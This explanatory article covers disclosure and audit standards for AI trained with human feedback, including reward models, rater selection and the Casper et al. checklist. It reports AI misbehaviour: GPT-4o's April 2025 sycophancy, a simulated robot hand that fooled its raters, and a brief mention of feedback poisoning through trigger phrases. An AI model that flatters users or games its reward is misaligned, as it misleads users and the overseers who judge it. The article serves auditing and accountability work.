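# Disclosure and auditing standards for AI systems trained with human feedback

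## How does human feedback shape an AI system, and what do disclosure and auditing mean here?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It accounts for much of how those chatbots behave, including their tone, what they refuse and how readily they agree with users. The company decides whom to ask for judgements, what to ask them about and how much weight to give their answers. Researchers have proposed that companies report these decisions (disclosure) and let outsiders check the reports (auditing). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists what companies should report.

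### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of a text. It continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, last revised November 2026), gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the numbering of years in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training (all training after the base model), gives two sentences on Bush and his terms of office, then stops.

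The classic method for turning a base model that rambles into an assistant that answers comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the base model GPT-3 became an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI later said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model the question-and-answer format. But good answers are slow to write, and each gives the model only one example to copy, with no information about which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible.

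Comparisons do carry that information, and people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write one. So the contractors next ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and records like these are called preference data.

From the preference data the team trained a reward model. This is a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number, a score for any answer to any prompt. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

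P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B, and 70 prefer A. Setting the probability of preferring A to 0.7 and solving for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training reaches this gap by reducing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to each rater's actual choice. The average loss per rater is 0.69 at a gap of zero and falls to its minimum, 0.61, at a gap of 0.85. At a gap of 2 it rises to 0.73, because the model then gives a low probability to B, which 30 raters chose.

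The score contains no other information about those 30 people. The gap is 0.85 whether they were careless or had a firm and reasonable objection to A. Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model of this kind can capture the majority's preferences and suppress the minority's as noise. Raters often disagree, and Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the people. The language model (in this role, the policy) writes answers to a set of prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The aim is to maximise

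E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score r over prompts x and the answers y that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref, which for InstructGPT was the model trained by imitation. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the policy now gives the answer divided by the probability the starting model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

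Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments. Training the policy too hard on the score alone leads it to produce text that scores well but that no rater would like, a failure known as over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues also added a third term, which rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text well, after its results dropped on some standard language tests.

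β looks like a technicality, but a lot can hang on it. If one solves the objective exactly, the odds of answer A against answer B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Take the 70–30 case again, with a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer. With β at 1, the finished model also splits 70–30. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, and the answer that 30 people preferred has all but disappeared. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the pull rather than what any particular chatbot does. Still, the same raters with the same opinions can lead to quite different models.

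The whole procedure has a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have fitted it to human values in general.

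### What has joined or replaced the human comparisons

By 2026 this three-step recipe is only one part of post-training, and some developers skip pieces of it altogether.

Cost partly explains the move from human to AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement costs roughly $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, made AI feedback widely known. People write a list of principles, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, and the developer trains on the rewritten versions. Then a model reads pairs of answers alongside a principle and picks the better one, and these picks replace human comparisons in training the reward model. A more recent variant uses rubrics, which are checklists for individual prompts, often also written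 by AI, that an AI grader applies to each answer.

People still supply judgement, but some of it now goes into wording the principles rather than comparing individual answers. AI feedback also has different errors from human feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data is consistent but biased, and that bias shows up systematically in the model trained on it. For instance, researchers have found that AI judges tend to favour their own answers over those of other models.

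Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, uses the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. In the exact solution above, an answer's score r equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The ratio is the finished model's probability of giving that answer divided by the starting model's. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels and the β term can replace r. The developer then adjusts the language model directly until its probabilities fit the raters' choices.

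Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't need preference data. The model attempts a maths problem or writes a piece of code, a program compares the answer with the known one or runs tests on the code, and the model gets a reward if it passes. The Allen Institute for AI used this method in 2024 as a small final stage for Tülu 3, with about 10,000 prompts, after a stage with about a million preference pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it the main part of training for its R1 model in 2025, then finished with a round that combined checkable problems with reward models trained on preferences.

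Some developers have since split training into more parts. For several 2026 models, the developer first trains a set of specialists, each with its own examples and reinforcement learning, and then trains one final model to match them on its own attempts. Lambert counts nine such specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a lecture at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. By these estimates, post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of the total at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while the training of base models fell from 67% to 7%.

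A disclosure form built around the InstructGPT recipe could miss most of how a newer model was trained. A developer filling it in in 2026 might truthfully report that it used few raters, because an AI judge made most of the comparisons, and that it had no reward model to evaluate, because it used DPO. Readers would learn almost nothing about the principles, the AI judge, the rubrics, the automatic tests or the specialists behind the final model. A standard can't safely leave out the automatic tests, because a test that passes sloppy code rewards the model for writing it.

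The older items still belong on the form, though. Lambert reports that companies across the industry regard human data as a substantial competitive advantage, and expects that AI feedback will never fully replace it. A standard that covered every reward signal, meaning any score a developer uses in training, would apply to both older and newer training methods.

### The choices that outsiders cannot see

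At each stage somebody makes a decision that a user of the finished chatbot has no direct way of seeing:

- Which prompts to collect judgements on. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English.
- Whom to hire as raters, and what screening test to give them.
- What to tell the raters. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, and then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models.
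- What to do when raters disagree: fold everyone into a single score, throw out the disputed cases, or model the different groups separately.
- Which principles or rubrics an AI judge applies, and which model does the judging.
- Which tasks to check automatically, and what counts as a pass.
- How heavily to penalise drift from the starting model, and when to stop.
- How to combine the stages or the specialists, and which of the resulting versions to release.

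The InstructGPT details in this list are available only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models since then have not released full details of their training. Reward models have been especially obscure. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that finished chatbots are heavily tested inside and outside the companies, while developers have historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. This gap is surprising because the reward model turns the raters' values into a number.

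### Disclosure, standards and audits

Disclosure means that a developer reports choices like these to people outside the company, either publicly or in confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, reserves the word "transparency" for information that everybody can read, but other people also use it for confidential reports to a regulator. In a tiered scheme, the developer does both, publishing a summary and giving auditors and regulators more detail.

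A disclosure standard is a fixed list of what a developer must report, in what detail and to whom. For example, it might require a developer to report how many raters it used, how it chose them and how often they agreed, rather than only that it trained the model with human feedback. Readers can then compare different companies' answers.

In an audit, someone other than the people who did the work checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated criterion. *Frontier AI Auditing* separates two activities, verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. For example, an auditor might recompute the 72.6% agreement rate from the raw comparison records. Evaluation measures a property of the system or the company, such as how often a chatbot drops a correct answer once the user objects. Dropping a correct answer in this way is a form of sycophancy, a model's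 tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An auditor can evaluate a chatbot whose developer has disclosed nothing, but verification needs a claim precise enough to be proved false. A good disclosure standard requires developers to make such claims.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, classify audits by the auditor's ties to the developer. The developer's own organisation carries out first-party audits, firms under contract to the developer carry out second-party audits, and bodies with no contractual relationship to it carry out third-party audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) counts regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among the outsiders already doing such work. The numbered terms are not used consistently, because *Frontier AI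 Auditing* applies "third-party" to auditors who get deep access to company secrets. Developers now usually grant such access by contract, which would make those auditors second-party under Hartmann and colleagues' definition. The terms internal, contracted and independent are plainer and avoid this confusion.

Auditors also differ in what they get to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the main kinds of access:

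- With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs and study its outputs, much as an ordinary user can.
- With white-box access, an auditor can inspect and experiment on the system's inner workings, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).
- With outside-the-box access, an auditor sees how the developer built and deployed the system, through its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

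Definitions of white-box access also vary. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data, so a company's statement that its auditors had "white-box access" could mean access with or without that data. The difference matters a great deal for human feedback, because the records of most of the choices listed above are kept outside the model itself. A developer could hand over every weight of its chatbot and still withhold the raters' instructions, the answers they rejected, and the reward model, which is separate from the model that users talk to.

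## What have researchers asked developers to disclose, and why?

Three papers from 2022 and 2023 set out which unpublished records outsiders should ask for when a company releases a chatbot. Thomas Krendl Gilbert co-wrote all three, so they are hardly independent, but their proposals are quite different. One describes a running record of what a system optimises, another argues for opening reward models to study, and the third, a survey by Casper and colleagues, contains a checklist for the whole RLHF process.

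### A running record of what a system optimises

By 2022, developers had a standard disclosure form called the model card, a short report on a model's intended uses and test results. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argued in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that model cards were too static.

A model card describes a model at one moment, but a chatbot's developer keeps collecting reactions from users, retraining the model on them and releasing new versions under the same name. Gilbert and colleagues thought that issuing a new card for each version would fall short, partly because one update can undo earlier efforts to reduce harm, and separate cards don't make anyone responsible for tracking such reversals. Cards also leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would show them they were wrong. The interface can also look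 exactly the same to users after the model behind it has changed.

The argument depends on distinguishing three types of feedback. In control feedback, a chatbot responds to the conversation so far, using fixed rules. In behaviour feedback, the developer changes those rules using data from the chatbot's use, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In exogenous feedback, the chatbot changes the world around it, for instance if people start to search the web or write differently. A card written on release day can cover control feedback reasonably well, but most behaviour and exogenous feedback happens after release.

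The authors' alternative is the Reward Report, a document that designers keep revising for as long as the system is in use. It has six parts:

- System details: who built and runs the system, since when, and whom to contact.
- Optimisation intent: what the system is for, which measures go into the reward, which ones the designers watch but leave out of it, and any known cases of similar systems gaming their reward.
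- Institutional interface: who has a stake in the system's behaviour, and how they can contest it.
- Implementation: how the designers built the reward and, if it has several terms, how they scaled them against each other. They also report how they collect data, how often they retrain and which engineering tricks made a surprising difference.
- Evaluation: how the designers tested the system before release, and how much those tests reveal about real use.
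- System maintenance: when they will next revise the report, which events would trigger an earlier revision, and a changelog.

Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between their proposed documentation and other kinds. Designers record what they changed, why, and what they expect to happen. At the next revision, they compare those expectations with what happened. Outsiders can hold the designers to these predictions, because a dated prediction about a named measure can be shown to be wrong.

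One of the paper's sample reports shows how much a good entry can reveal. It covers an imagined deployment of a system that guides self-driving cars so as to smooth out stop-and-go traffic near a freeway exit in California. The report gives the whole reward:

reward = v_des − |v_des − v| − α · Σ max(h_max − h_i, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic and v_des is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. The gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle in front is h_i, the smallest gap that goes unpenalised is h_max (one second), and α is a weight of 0.1. Anyone can use these numbers to work out how the designers weighed speed against following distance. The penalty is one point if traffic runs one metre per second below the desired speed, and also one point if 20 cars each follow half a second too closely. A road safety official might think that a poor trade-off and could say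 so before any car moved. If α were 1 instead of 0.1, two cars following that closely would be enough for a one-point penalty.

The paper's main example is a real chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which Meta launched in August 2022 and designed to improve through users' reactions. Meta had published the underlying language model and a good deal of information about the chatbot, and Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with its designers, so they were about as well placed to fill in a report as outsiders could expect to be.

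Users of Meta's chatbot could vote each message up or down and pick a reason for a down-vote, but they rarely did. They liked about 4% of the largest version's messages, flagged about 1% as off-topic, and flagged about 1% as nonsensical. People may vote only on exceptionally good or bad messages, in which case, according to the report, the chatbot could be far worse than the votes suggest. The reliability of the votes matters because Meta planned to train on them, after filtering out users whom a classifier marked as hostile. When paid workers judged a sample of the same messages, they agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

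Other entries contain little information. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model, and the entries on measurement and on engineering tricks are blank. The writers could only pose a question about the use of data: how would Meta weigh users' votes against the paid workers' labels it had used in the initial training? OpenAI faced much the same question three years later.

A template like this has some value because it can show outsiders what they don't know, but it can't make a developer disclose that information. For a company more guarded than Meta was here, most of the implementation section would be empty.

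### Opening reward models to study

A reader can learn nearly everything about the traffic reward from its formula. A chatbot's reward model has no formula that people can read this way, so they have to run it on text to find out what it rewards.

Lambert and colleagues argue, partly on historical grounds, that outsiders should be able to examine reward models. Engineers developed reinforcement learning for problems where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy. Developers now use the same methods to maximise a score for what people prefer, and that score means what they intend only if several assumptions hold. Preferences must be measurable as numbers and stable for long enough to be useful, though people's preferences change. Adding up different people's preferences must make sense, and choices between pairs of answers must capture what people value. Economists and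 philosophers have long argued over assumptions like these without settling them. Developers adopt them anyway when they train a reward model, and if one is false, the scores will contain an error that only people with access to the model can look for directly.

Lambert and colleagues point out that a developer may reuse a reward model to train its next chatbot. Outsiders can experiment with a closed chatbot but not with a private reward model, so a flaw in the reward model could pass from one chatbot to the next without outsiders having a chance to find it.

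The paper lists many questions about reward models, sorted by data, model and optimisation. Some are about whether paid raters follow their written instructions or their own values, and whether judging many examples in a row changes their preferences. Because developers usually build a reward model from a base model, another question is how much of its scoring comes from the raters and how much from biases that were already there. Others are whether training treats a preference about health advice the same as one about food, and whether the policy's behaviour keeps moving towards what the developer told the raters to look for as its score rises during training. According to the paper, researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning routinely publish the curves that would help answer this last question, while RLHF researchers often report only a final accuracy figure.

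Lambert and colleagues want developers to share more about their reward models through open or partly open releases. They also want developers to specify what a model of human preferences should and should not encode. They concede that this may make chatbots perform worse in the short term.

Direct preference optimisation, then only months old, produces no separate reward model to release, which posed a problem for the authors' proposal. They thought this would make it harder to see how values enter the chatbot, though removing a training step might also remove some errors. Their questions would still apply, but auditors would need other ways to answer them, probably starting from the preference data.

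### A checklist for the whole process

Casper and colleagues place their checklist at the end of a long survey of what goes wrong with RLHF. The checklist is for companies that use RLHF to train models for high-stakes or safety-critical uses. Each item is a detail that could point to a risk if a company disclosed it. The table below gives all eleven items under the paper's four headings. The right-hand column combines the reasons Casper and colleagues give for the items with failures from their survey. Red teaming, which appears several times, means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

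| Heading | What to disclose | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining process and its data | Biases from web text that survive later training |
| Human feedback | How the developer selected and trained raters | Raters who are malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task |
| Human feedback | How it chose examples for rating, and how it guarded against poisoning if they came from a public app | Examples unlike real use, or users who plant bad feedback, such as favouring harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appears |
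| Human feedback | The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Feedback too sparse or too crude to convey what people want |
| Human feedback | Quality checks and consistency between raters | Careless ratings, or raters who pass the work to a chatbot |
| Reward model | The loss function and how it handles disagreement | A score that treats minority views as noise |
| Reward model | Test results, including red teaming | High scores for answers that people would not want on reflection |
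| Policy | Test results, including red teaming and checks for risky capabilities such as deceiving people | A chatbot that misleads its raters, or behaves well in training and badly in use |
| Systemic safety measures | Internal and external audits and red teaming | Problems that testers found but outsiders never heard about |
| Systemic safety measures | Expected risks and likely failures | Harms that the developer foresaw and did nothing about |
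| Systemic safety measures | Plans for monitoring and correcting failures after release | A company with no means of noticing or reversing a mistake |

The type of feedback looks like a minor entry, but Casper and colleagues give an example of how much can depend on it. Suppose a rater always sees an answer of type A as worth 1. An answer of type B strikes the rater as worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% the rater overlooks its merits and gives it 0. In comparisons, A wins 60% of the time, so the chatbot learns to give answers of type A. Yet B's average score is 4, four times A's. Had the developer asked for scores instead of comparisons, it would have trained the opposite behaviour. (Scores have their own troubles, since people use scales inconsistently.)

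Some failures in the survey don't clearly fall under any item on the checklist. In one, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people judging it saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. None of the eleven items calls for developers to disclose what raters could see or how long they had to look.

A bigger omission is the reinforcement learning stage. Under "policy", developers need only report test results. They need not disclose how strongly they penalised drift from the starting model, when they stopped training, or how they combined several rewards into one. In the earlier example with a 70–30 split between raters, cutting the penalty β from 1 to 0.1 nearly eliminated the minority's answer. A company could make that change without having to change anything it disclosed about raters, data or the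 reward model. Only the test results might reveal it, and only if someone had tested for it.

Casper and colleagues give three reasons why companies should disclose this information. First, outsiders would learn what level of scrutiny and safety checking each company treats as normal. Second, companies would have a stronger incentive to reduce risks, and outsiders would get ideas for holding them to account. Third, safety researchers would understand RLHF better and could track whether its problems are being solved, which is the reason Casper and colleagues consider most relevant to their paper. What companies need to disclose depends on who will use it. Researchers tracking technical progress need detailed data from many companies, while a regulator holding one company to account might need only a few precise commitments.

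Publishing training details could help other people build powerful models and misuse them. Researchers who call for disclosure accept this risk for details that are critical to a model's capabilities. But they think a company can often describe a safety measure without explaining how to build a powerful model, and where it can't, it could disclose the details privately to auditors under contract. This answer works well for something like the rate of agreement between raters, which reveals little, but less well for a company's methods of choosing examples. Those methods may be useless to a terrorist but valuable to a competitor, and private disclosure only partly meets that separate objection.

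The paper describes more specific policy prescriptions as "beyond our scope" and leaves open how companies should document these risks. Its checklist gives subjects for a disclosure standard that someone else would have to write. It sets no level of detail, so a company could meet the item on raters with a sentence or a hundred pages, and it includes no timetable or procedure for checking the answers.

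### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Readers can try the checklist on an OpenAI release, because the company later published much of what it knew before the release.

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. OpenAI rolled out a new version on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it had improved when the model saved memories and how it solved science and maths problems, and had made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The entry did not describe how OpenAI had trained the new version. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets an update* (2025) remarked that, as usual, there was no official changelog. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark results because the improvements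 were hard to quantify.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

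OpenAI first published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then published a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) had found the first account "relatively thin", but in a blog post with the same title as the second, he compared that one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

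The second account describes training with several reward signals, whose relative weighting shapes how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and made other changes, including some related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is better evidence of what changed than of how much each change contributed.

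Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, as did its A/B tests, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each candidate in what staff call "vibe checks", said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its own behaviour specification discouraged sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

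Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added detail from interviews for The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In A/B tests of a handful of candidates, users preferred the answers of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. When OpenAI's teams examined it after the complaints, they found they had given too much weight to the conversations users liked.

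### Would the checklist have helped?

If OpenAI had filled in the checklist honestly on 23 April, it would have had to report that it was training on ChatGPT users' votes, because the item on examples covers feedback from a public app. Under the type of feedback, it would have described the votes as thumbs up or down. Outsiders would have learned something new from this. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the votes in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. In its first account, OpenAI had written as though learning from the votes were routine, so outsiders could not easily tell what was new even after the rollback.

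The most informative answers would have been the ones on expected risks and on testing. OpenAI says that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so an honest list of expected risks would have included it. The report on the policy's test results would have contained no test for it, so anyone comparing the two would have seen that a known risk had gone untested. Such a test was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

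There are two reasons not to overstate this. The question about public apps is meant to detect sabotage, but the problem at OpenAI seems to have come from ordinary people who enjoyed praise, so a company could describe its defences against trolls in full without mentioning flattery. The report on test results would also have included the favourable A/B tests, which would have reassured some readers, as they did OpenAI's managers.

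It is harder to say whether the testers' doubts would have been disclosed. The checklist covers internal audits and red teaming, but OpenAI treats vibe checks as something separate. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the team never put its worries into a formal test record, but then a disclosure written from the formal records would have left out the best warning OpenAI had.

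The checklist has no item on how a company decides to release a model, so OpenAI would not have had to say what happens when testers and A/B tests disagree. It also leaves out the measures a company uses to choose between finished candidates. This second omission is serious, because a company that picks the version that brings people back every day is optimising for daily return, even if the reward signal never includes it. A Reward Report would have covered these measures. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to list both the measures they use to tune a system and those in the reward itself.

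The checklist also lacks a rule about when to fill it in. Without one, OpenAI would probably not have filled it in for this update, because the company published safety reports for what it called big new launches and expected this one to be "fairly subtle". It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, under the same name. Gilbert and colleagues had this situation in mind when they proposed a changelog and a list of events that would trigger a new report.

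Even a changelog would need a fixed point of comparison, because a company that compares each version only with the one before can drift a long way in small steps that all look acceptable. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's notes that month described it as more intuitive and collaborative, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates.

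After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgements, and include notes on known limitations with each incremental update. Its entry for the 28 May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant describes answers that are easier to read and more natural, but lists no limitations and does not describe how OpenAI trained the model.

Casper and colleagues, who published their checklist in 2023, wanted companies to answer such questions before anything went wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission was already asking OpenAI similar questions at the time, but in response to problems with ChatGPT. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. This was nearly 14 months after the GPT-4o update and four months after OpenAI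 retired the model from ChatGPT.

### Why the weights matter

According to OpenAI, a change in the balance between its reward signals best explains the episode. An example with invented numbers shows why listing the signals would not have been enough.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The chatbot could give a candid answer or a flattering one, and two signals score each of them:

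| | Main reward | Thumbs-up signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Flattering answer | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The developer multiplies the thumbs-up score by a weight, w, and adds the result to the main reward. The candid answer's total is 2.0 + 0.2w and the flattering answer's is 1.5 + 1.0w. The totals are equal when 0.8w = 0.5, or w = 0.625. Training favours the candid answer if w is lower than that and the flattering answer if it is higher.

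The candid answer scores 2.1 against the other answer's 2.0 at a weight of 0.5, and 2.15 against 2.25 at a weight of 0.75. Training can magnify these small margins. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the exact solution from the first section shows that a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. The trained chatbot would then give the candid answer 73% of the time at the lower weight and 27% at the higher one.

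The developer could cause the same reversal without changing the thumbs-up weight. With w fixed at 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher once the weight on the main reward falls from 1 to below 0.8. Only the ratio between the two weights determines which answer scores higher, so OpenAI's description of a weakened main signal fits this case just as well. A developer might therefore truthfully report that it had not changed the weight on users' votes, even though the reversal had occurred.

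Even the ratio means little without the scale of the scores. If the developer multiplied every thumbs-up score by ten, flattery would win at any weight above 0.0625, which sounds negligible. A useful disclosure would therefore state each signal's weight and how widely its scores typically vary. Letting an auditor run pairs of candid and flattering answers through every signal and add up the totals would be better still, which is a practical reason for the access that Lambert and colleagues want.

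Of the proposals from 2022 and 2023, the Reward Report comes closest to covering this because it includes a question about how designers scaled the terms of a reward against each other. The checklist by Casper and colleagues has no such question. A company could answer the checklist by saying that it trained its chatbot on a main reward model and on users' votes. That would be true at a weight of 0.5 or 0.75, so readers couldn't tell whether to expect the chatbot to be candid or to flatter them.

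## What should be disclosed about the people who give feedback?

The checklist by Casper and colleagues sets no required level of detail, so the table below puts vague answers beside ones that an outsider could use. The table also covers raters' pay and notice to users, which the checklist omits. The quoted sentences are invented.

| Subject | An empty entry | A useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | "Skilled people from around the world" | Numbers by country, language, age and profession; the firms that hired them; the screening test and its pass mark |
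| Instructions | "Raters judged helpfulness and safety" | The full text, dated, with every later change |
| Prompts | "A diverse set of prompts" | Sources, languages and topics by share, and how the developer produced the answers |
| Agreement | "Agreement was high" | Rates by topic and by group of raters, and what happened to disputed cases |
| Quality and sabotage | "Rigorous quality control" | The share of work rejected and why, and the most influence one account can have |
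| Pay and protection | "Fair compensation" | Hourly pay by country, counting unpaid time; support for people who read disturbing text |
| Users' data | "We may use data to improve our services" | Which products, which signals, since when, and whether users must opt out |

### Who the raters are

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper is a good example of disclosure about raters. The researchers found their contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on the first two tasks and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the replies, though they made the final choice subjectively. These details show that the test favoured people who already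 saw things much as OpenAI's researchers did, which a table of ages and nationalities would not have revealed.

The paper has such a table too, based on a voluntary survey that 19 contractors answered. About half of them described themselves as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had a degree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, describes 21 survey respondents who were more likely to be white and American. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a company's pool of raters can change a lot in two years, so a description of it needs a date. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published, found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

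Does it matter who they are? Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, using this score:

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to shift to match the group's. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If the model always picks "a great deal", while half the group picks that and half picks the next option down, W is 0.5 and the score is 0.83.

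Answers from OpenAI's base model davinci were almost as similar to those of conservatives (0.773) as to those of liberals (0.774). For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the similarity scores were 0.683 for conservatives and 0.721 for liberals. davinci was closer to people earning under $30,000 than to those earning over $100,000, while text-davinci-003 was closer to the richer group. text-davinci-003 was also further than davinci from all these groups, apparently because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and no large group of people answers so uniformly.

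The groups that text-davinci-003 matched best resembled the InstructGPT contractors. Santurkar and colleagues noticed this but warned in a footnote against inferring who the raters were, because OpenAI's production data and raters were not public. The raters may have caused the model's lean, but the prompts or the instructions might have caused it instead. Training on human feedback doesn't seem to cause it by itself, since AI21's model trained that way showed no such shift. Researchers would have needed OpenAI's private records to determine the cause.

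### How the mix of raters can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer recruits from two groups. People in group 1 prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and people in group 2 prefer it 30% of the time. The developer pools all the choices and fits a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section.

| Raters from group 1 / group 2 | Pooled preference for A | Score gap, A minus B |
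|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% | −0.41 |

No rater's preferences change from row to row, but A wins comfortably in the first row and loses in the last. A falls behind when group 1's share of the raters drops below 40%.

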